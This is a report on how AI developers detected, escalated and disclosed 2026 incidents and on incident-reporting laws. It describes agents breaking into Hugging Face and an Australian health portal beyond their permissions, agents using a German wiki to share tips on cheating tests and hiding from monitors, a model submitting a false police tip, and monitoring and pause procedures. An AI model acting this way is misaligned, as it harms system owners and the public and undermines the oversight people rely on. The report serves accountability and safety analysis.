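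Asking for conclusive evidence is reasonable because a pause usually does much less harm than an incident. If, for example, pausing a test does 1 unit of harm and letting a real incident continue does 200, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above 0.5%. The actual incident harmed OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. OpenAI halted one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

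The rule is not yet a full default action, because a person still has to pause the run, and the agents keep running if nobody answers the page. In August OpenAI was building a system to end tests automatically when staff don't respond. Tired responders might also learn to dismiss alerts quickly, so somebody outside the three teams should check a sample of the alerts they rule false.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors did not run on these tests at the time, so extending them is a real improvement. But OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so catching it is a fairly easy test. An early alert is also useful only if people act on it, and the June alert had already given two weeks' warning.

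OpenAI's monitoring now covers reinforcement learning (training by reward) and tests in which models use tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the training and tests themselves.

The company is also adding misalignment to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The additions will list behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and name the teams that must respond. They will also specify who may stop a run, who coordinates notices to affected parties and who approves a restart. Approving a restart deserves as much care as stopping a run, because the agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming on 7 July.

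### What developers publish

Outsiders can judge most developers' procedures only from their published safety frameworks, which describe how each company plans to manage the gravest risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks for the safety group SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

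| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for a company that matched the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap between the typical company and the best available practice is widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decisions. This should also be one of the easier gaps to close, because a company can decide this week who has the power to stop a training run, while measuring a model's dangers may require new research.

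Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

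Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the rating measures whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether staff follow it, and that some of the scoring is subjective. The rating also covers risk management in general, so a company could score well and still have a poor call list. The work first appeared in December 2025, before OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule.

OpenAI's newer documents specify which teams are paged in the first hour and what those teams must do, but they are vaguer about the board. OpenAI describes its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as providing independent oversight, but gives no deadline in that description for telling the committee about an incident. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, it announced that the committee was overseeing the review, but it has not said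 when the committee first heard about the break-in.

The large developers also leave themselves discretion over when to bring in outsiders. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI provides for working with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

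Developers may have more detailed procedures that they don't publish, and they have good reason to keep names and phone numbers private. But they could safely publish job titles and time limits. US universities already have to list the job titles of the people who can start an emergency alert.

### When the usual route fails

Employees need another way to report a concern when their first warning has no effect. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions where they can, but lets them go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous reporting line at any time. Compliance consults experts and may decide that the right people are already handling the concern. Otherwise, it can escalate it to senior leaders, an internal group of safety leaders or the board's safety committee.

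OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such timeframes for safety concerns. A route like this suits a long-running disagreement about a model's safeguards better than an incident in progress. In July, only four days passed between the restart of the tests and the first intrusion at Hugging Face.

An anonymous line also depends on the employee recognising the danger. The team that noticed the agents' activity in May may have thought that it was minor, or that someone else was handling it. A rule that automatically sends reports of certain behaviour to a second team would be more useful in such cases.

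Staff can also report concerns to outside authorities, such as regulators, the police or Congress, without telling OpenAI first, and the policy forbids retaliation for doing so in good faith. But a private evaluator is not such an authority, and the same policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An employee could therefore be dismissed for talking to an evaluator, unless the company has authorised the conversation as part of their job.

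### Evaluators inside the company

Until this year, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely before release, so they saw little of how a developer used its models internally. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators access similar to what employees doing the same kind of work have, including access to internal systems, staff and documents.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, made the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, made the second after the Hugging Face break-in, spending six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The incident was also so large that they had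 to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

An evaluator is a useful recipient only if the developer can't suppress what it finds, and the terms on this have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. The team has six people, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may redact a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model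 design.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

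This restriction keeps rumours out of published reports. It also gives OpenAI some control over what staff say in conversation, which may be the only early evidence of a problem. Letting Apollo report a refusal is a good safeguard because readers at least learn that something is missing.

Evaluators also need someone to report urgent findings to. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer put one senior employee in charge of responding to evaluators. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body if the company failed to deal with them. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. These would help outsiders judge the company, but during an incident the private route to the board matters far more.

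Evaluators can only escalate what they know about, and METR came to OpenAI after the damage had happened. A developer with evaluators on site could send its most severe alerts to them and to its own teams at the same time. The evaluators could then ask why a run was still going and take the question to the board if the answer was poor, so they wouldn't need the power to stop the run themselves. The drawback is that a few more people would learn about security flaws before they were fixed.

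### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the technical contact for METR.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of both sides. On 1 September the news site The Information had published a story about the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI began a leak investigation and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It mainly suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher whom METR had contracted to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Some of the three had messaged with him on Signal, a private messaging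 app, and set the messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material.

OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company calls it a "breach of trust".

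The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He points out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he had permission to discuss it and had first removed company secrets. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it and reported the mistake within minutes. METR declined to comment.

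These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have had a mandate to talk to METR and still have used an app that OpenAI hadn't approved. The January policy listed unapproved channels as misconduct, which supports OpenAI. But the researchers say that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still working out its rules as it went, which would make it much easier to break them in good faith. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and the disappearing messages have removed some of the evidence that could have settled the matter.

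The effect of these dismissals on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but it fits the research on silence at work, in which people judge the risks of speaking up by what happened to others. A vague explanation makes this worse, because employees who don't know what led to a dismissal may avoid anything that might have caused it.

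### What staff may tell an evaluator

The main argument for letting staff speak freely to evaluators is that evaluators often don't know what to ask. At OpenAI, the most important fact about the weeks before the break-in was that staff had already seen the message board. An evaluator who could read only documents selected by managers might never have learned this, but a short conversation with the right engineer could have revealed it. Free conversation also gives a worried employee a second person to tell, one who doesn't depend on the company for promotion.

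Developers also have good reasons to control information. They hold customers' data, details of unrepaired security flaws and designs that competitors or foreign governments would like to steal. Free Press Journal mentions an arrest, a few weeks before the dismissals, over the alleged bugging of sensitive meetings at OpenAI. An evaluator who works with several rival developers could accidentally pass on a secret. Anthropic has given METR unusually broad access but still tells staff not to share its models' architectures (their internal designs), because it considers the risk of leaks high.

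A developer can give an evaluator most safety information without exposing such secrets. To judge the events of June and July, an evaluator needed to know what the agents did, who noticed and why the tests continued, none of which requires describing how OpenAI built the model.

Architecture is the difficult exception, because a new design can itself be dangerous. The three researchers were worried about designs that let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where monitors can't read it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule relies partly on monitors that read this reasoning, so such a design could weaken the trigger for the whole notification order. If staff can't discuss architecture at all, they can't explain this problem to an evaluator. One compromise is to let them describe the effect but not the design. For example, they could say that the monitors catch a smaller share of planted bad behaviour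 in the new model than in the old one.

In a letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. KJZZ reports that a research leader at OpenAI told staff the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI would say this whether or not it meant it, and treats the quality of the new rules as an early test of whether it did.

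Good rules would list the facts that staff may always give an evaluator, such as the time of an alert and the names of the people who received it. They would also provide an approved channel that keeps a record, which protects the employee as much as the company. Staff who are unsure about something not on the list could ask a named person who did not run the project. If that person hasn't answered within a day, the evaluator should at least hear that the company is withholding something, and on what subject.

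## When outsiders learned of AI incidents in 2026

The delay between a model's misbehaviour and an outsider's response has three parts: the time the developer takes to detect what the model did, the time it then takes to tell the affected party, and the time that party takes to act. Better monitoring shortens only the first part, sending the notice earlier shortens only the second, and having the recipient check its inbox closely shortens only the third. Critics of late disclosure usually quote the total, which doesn't show which part was slow.

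| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 54 days | 29 days | About 5½ days to close the portal, 9 to tell the prime minister's office |
| False murder tip, Philadelphia | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days at most |
| German-language programming wiki | No date from OpenAI | Leaders knew for weeks before the news broke, according to Reuters | Moderators were already deleting posts |

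### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes health statistics through an old online portal. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a research task about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model worked as an agent, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When the portal blocked access to some of the data, the model found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and unpublished totals, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

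The times below are in Australian Eastern time and come mostly from Information Age's account of almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent broke in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in |
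| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | After a weekend, they start testing whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September, 5:26 p.m. | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber agency |
| 15 September, 6:00 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline |
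| 17 September | The agency briefs advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office tells the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

### Where the time went

About 88½ days passed between the break-in and the closure of the portal. Detection took 61% of that time, OpenAI's delay in sending a notice 33%, and the agency's response 6%.

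OpenAI found the break-in only because it was reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, which is consistent with the Australian documents after allowing for the time difference. Services Australia never noticed the agent. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to ask why government systems had not detected it.

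OpenAI then waited 29 days to send a notice. The agent had apparently done no lasting damage, but it had found a security hole that anyone on the internet could use and that the portal's owner didn't know about. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between someone finding a weakness and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even the day and a half that the email lay unread was longer than that.

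Press reports often give the total delay before the notice as 84 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, US time, to 10 September, Australian time. Measured in one time zone, the delay was just under 83 days.

The inbox was a reasonable place to report a software flaw, since Services Australia had set it up for that purpose. But Gallagher admitted that staff checked it only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI could easily have found a better contact. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics. Either Altman knew about the break-in by then and could have mentioned it, or the news had not reached him in about three weeks.

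### Inside the government

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff treated it as one. They took until 15 September to test whether the flaw existed. But OpenAI had also written that its model had read internal files and created a test file on the server. That was a report of an intrusion, and the agency could have passed it to ASD on the afternoon of 11 September, marked as unconfirmed.

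Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, sent an early notice of this kind only to colleagues, giving other technology executives an "initial heads-up" on 14 September, before the tests were finished. ASD heard more than a day later, and the portal went offline 34 minutes after that.

The agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and news of it moved slowly up through the government. McDonald planned to brief the minister's office at a regular catch-up meeting. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up that year to deal with risks from AI, heard on Saturday 19 September. An aide to Gallagher had asked that afternoon whether the agency had involved the institute, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised". McDonald replied that checking and fixing the flaw had come first. A written notification order for AI incidents would have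 included the institute, so nobody would have had to remember to tell it.

The low rating was defensible, because the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the claims system. Albanese later called the direct implications minor. But the rating relied partly on OpenAI's description of what its agent had done. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later OpenAI published an apology, and Anews' summary of it lists credentials among the things the model accessed. The agency was sensible to keep checking its own logs after OpenAI's assurance.

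The services minister's office also worried about losing control of the announcement. On 18 September an aide noticed that OpenAI had started publishing other incidents, and asked whether it would publish this one. McDonald said the agency would ask OpenAI to agree to release nothing without mutual consent. Keeping a flaw secret makes sense while it is still open, but the portal had been offline for three days. Albanese told the public on 24 September, two weeks after the email.

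### Apologies and a review

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and also objected to how it had sent the notice, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon apologised again in person on 6 October. Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify the relevant parties immediately and send regular updates, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI was also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other cases.

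The Australian government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them. The reviewers asked the government to consider mandatory reporting with time limits, and to explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses promptly. These protections matter because the reviewers also raised the possibility of new criminal offences, and a company that fears prosecution has a reason to delay its report while it keeps checking its facts.

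The government has published the reviewers' recommendations but not their findings, so outsiders can't see how they divided the blame. Ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". Marles said the full report shows that Australia's cyber agencies are among the best in the world, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the reviewers evidently saw room for improvement, because one recommendation is to clarify when agencies must report and escalate their own incidents. Two years earlier, the national auditor had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

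### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic explained that the model had been making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected webpages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions had apparently considered how a model could harm a website, but not how a believable lie could harm the people who read it.

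Anthropic notified the police on Wednesday 7 October. It told them that it had discovered the tip on 28 September and had then stopped the automated test, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had known nothing about the tip, Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. They searched their records and found that the website had marked it as spam, so it had never reached investigators. They then announced the incident, shortly before Anthropic published its report on 9 October.

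The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection accounted for 72 of the 81 days. The other nine are awkward for Anthropic because its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that the company would notify Australian authorities of any such incident "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic had by then known about the Philadelphia tip for eight days and had not yet told the police, though nine days is arguably still "a matter of days".

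Anthropic described this and its other newly disclosed cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That was true of the tip, but only the police could establish it, because the spam marking was in their records. If the tip had reached a detective, someone might have spent those nine days looking for a person who didn't exist, or told a grieving family about a new witness.

According to the White House statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic gave the details of its incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, the new federal unit that oversees AI, on 9 October. The police had heard two days earlier, which was a sensible order because they might have been acting on the fake tip.

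### A wiki full of agents

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup.

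It is unclear when OpenAI found out, and its public statement gave no date. The researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and they inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. This inference is reasonable but rests on circumstantial evidence.

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and had hidden it while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters published its report. It denied that its lawyers had pressured employees or discouraged an investigation, but that denial doesn't address the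 allegation about executives.

OpenAI's main defence was that it had treated the wiki as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, whereas Hugging Face had followed its usual procedure for security incidents. A security procedure directs staff to contact the owner of the affected system, but staff can study misalignment and publish their findings later without telling a website's owner. OpenAI added that neither it nor the rest of the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and that it was "past time" to write one.

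The label had some basis. Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents didn't have to break in, and they stole nothing from it. The Next Web also points out that the incident doesn't fit neatly into the categories of the European code that OpenAI had signed. But the wiki's moderators were an affected party whichever team at OpenAI handled the problem, because they had to clean up after agents that were working around them.

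The trigger for notification could be the effect on outsiders. If a model had entered, altered or misused something that belongs to somebody else, the owner would get a notice. This rule would cover the Medicare portal, the police form and the wiki, and staff could send the notices before deciding whether each incident was a security breach.

Other outsiders had an interest in the wiki. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The European Commission received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

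### Checking the facts first

OpenAI attributed its delay over the Medicare portal to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. There is a decent case for checking first. An agent's log may record an attack that never worked, and a mistaken notice sends another organisation's security team looking for an intruder who was never there. An early figure can mislead people, as Optus's early figure of ten failed calls did. A message about an open flaw is dangerous if it reaches the wrong person. OpenAI had to consider these risks on a large scale, since by October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

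These reasons justify some checking, but 29 days is hard to defend. Services Australia confirmed the flaw four days after reading the email, including a weekend. The agency had an easier task because OpenAI had told it where to look, but that is also the best argument for an early notice. A server's owner has its logs and may test it freely, while a developer that repeated the attack to confirm the flaw would be breaking in a second time. OpenAI could not have found out by itself how sensitive the files were, or whether anyone else had used the same flaw.

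If Anews' account of the credentials is right, the notice was not fully reliable even after the long check. OpenAI could have sent the agency a short message on 13 August, telling it that an OpenAI model had probably entered the portal, that the company was still checking what the model had read, and whom to call with questions. If the agency had responded as quickly as it did to the actual notice, it would have closed the portal around 18 August, four weeks earlier than it did. A false alarm would have taken a few days of a security team's time.

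The Philadelphia incident needed even less checking. Anthropic had to establish what the model had typed and where, and the police could then look for the tip. Anthropic may have spent part of the nine days preparing its notices to other agencies and its public report, but the police did not need to wait for either. The agents' wiki posts were public, so OpenAI mainly had to match them to its own records.

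The number of organisations involved is also a weak excuse. If each notice took two hours to write and deliver, 100 notices would take 200 hours, or one working week for five people. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour.

The longest part of each delay came before discovery, so prompt notices would not have shortened it. If OpenAI and Anthropic had sent notices on the day of discovery, Services Australia would still have waited 54 days and the Philadelphia police 72. Both discoveries came from reviews of old records, and only monitoring during the tests could have found the incidents much sooner.

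Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". Kwon also said that the company now monitors its models live during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in unexpected ways. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, this monitoring allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

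## Reporting rules and deadlines for AI developers

None of the main reporting rules for AI developers would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia that an agent had broken into the Medicare portal. California, New York and the European Union have all set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but their rules mostly cover incidents that have already caused serious harm. The reports also go to government offices rather than to the owner of the system that a model has entered.

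### Four rules compared

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts extra duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 while complaining that it was too vague, and later amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk dates the final signature to 27 March 2026.

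The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories. The European Commission has expected signatories to follow the code since August 2025 and was due to start enforcement in August 2026. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, must show in another adequate way that it complies with the Act.

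Article 73 of the AI Act is a separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and doesn't cover the general models they are built on. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys. Article 73 will have little practical effect until those duties begin.

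| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| SB 53, urgent cases | An incident of this kind that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
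| RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents as SB 53 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, in the governor's summary |
| EU code | A serious incident involving the model | The European AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
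| Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system on the EU market | The national market surveillance authority | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, usually 15 otherwise | The provider becomes aware of the incident |

California's reporting triggers are hard to meet. Only the trigger about deception can apply when nobody has suffered harm. The deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

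New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but the difference may be smaller in practice because developers can argue under both laws about when they knew that an odd event was a critical safety incident. Listed companies can similarly argue about when a data breach became material.

According to IRMI, a New York report needs only four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies for reporting, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also send reports. The EU code requires more information, but in stages. After the first report, the developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then has 60 days to send a final report on the causes and remedies.

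California keeps developers' reports confidential, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing how often developers report incidents.

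### What US federal law requires

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. CNA explained in September 2026 that the existing duties come from laws triggered by other events. A listed company must disclose a cyber incident that matters to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads people about its safeguards. Prosecutors could use fraud or cyber crime laws if a company recklessly let its model break the law. But a developer that sees something alarming in a test, with no data breach and no harm to investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to disclose it.

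In August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary framework with the large developers for government review of their new models. The public can't read it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials presented the final text to the companies at a meeting but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were essentially relying on memory. The framework contained no process for reporting incidents to the public. Even if it had, a duty officer can't follow a notification order without a written copy.

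The administration took a harder line in October, after Anthropic disclosed the incidents, including the false murder tip. The Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies had a national security duty to report every security incident immediately and repair the harm. Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, demanded that Anthropic be fully open with everyone concerned and with the public, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The force also expected companies to compensate those they had harmed and cooperate with state and federal law enforcement.

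Unlike the state laws, this demand covers affected parties. It is also much broader, with no minimum level of harm. But it was a statement by officials, not a law, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it came with no stated sanctions or means of checking compliance. The word "immediately" also leaves a company to decide how much checking it may do before reporting, a question on which OpenAI and the Australian government disagreed.

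By November, the unit's officials had urged federal agencies at a White House meeting to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, because the threat of regulatory action could discourage reports. This account comes from Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg story based on an unnamed official. Emil Michael, the unit's deputy head, also described work with AI companies on protocols for reporting incidents, which could set the deadlines missing from the October statement.

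Congress had passed no law on reporting AI incidents by September, according to Axios. One bill would require developers to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", CNA reported. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) describes two more bills from July. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt a model, and a bipartisan House bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. A halt or an audit would be useful, but neither would alert the owner of a hacked server. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

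The state deadlines may not last. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Trump administration wants one federal law to replace separate state laws, a goal in tension with New York's 72-hour rule.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its own rules on 16 September 2026, soon after the news about the wiki. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a voluntary process, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* set out in more detail:

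1. Any employee may flag a possible case of misalignment and ask OpenAI to disclose it.
2. Safety and alignment teams assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether OpenAI should publish it.
3. They put the case on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notice to a third party, have no fixed date.
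4. If OpenAI publishes the case, its report covers what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour.

The targets should make simple cases public much sooner. OpenAI admitted that it had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had added them to the documents that accompany a new model. It published six reports with the framework, and the oldest case was 11 months old. In that case, described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to a public website and then tried to cite it. Twelve business days are about 16 calendar days, so a case like this would now become public within weeks even if it needed some investigation.

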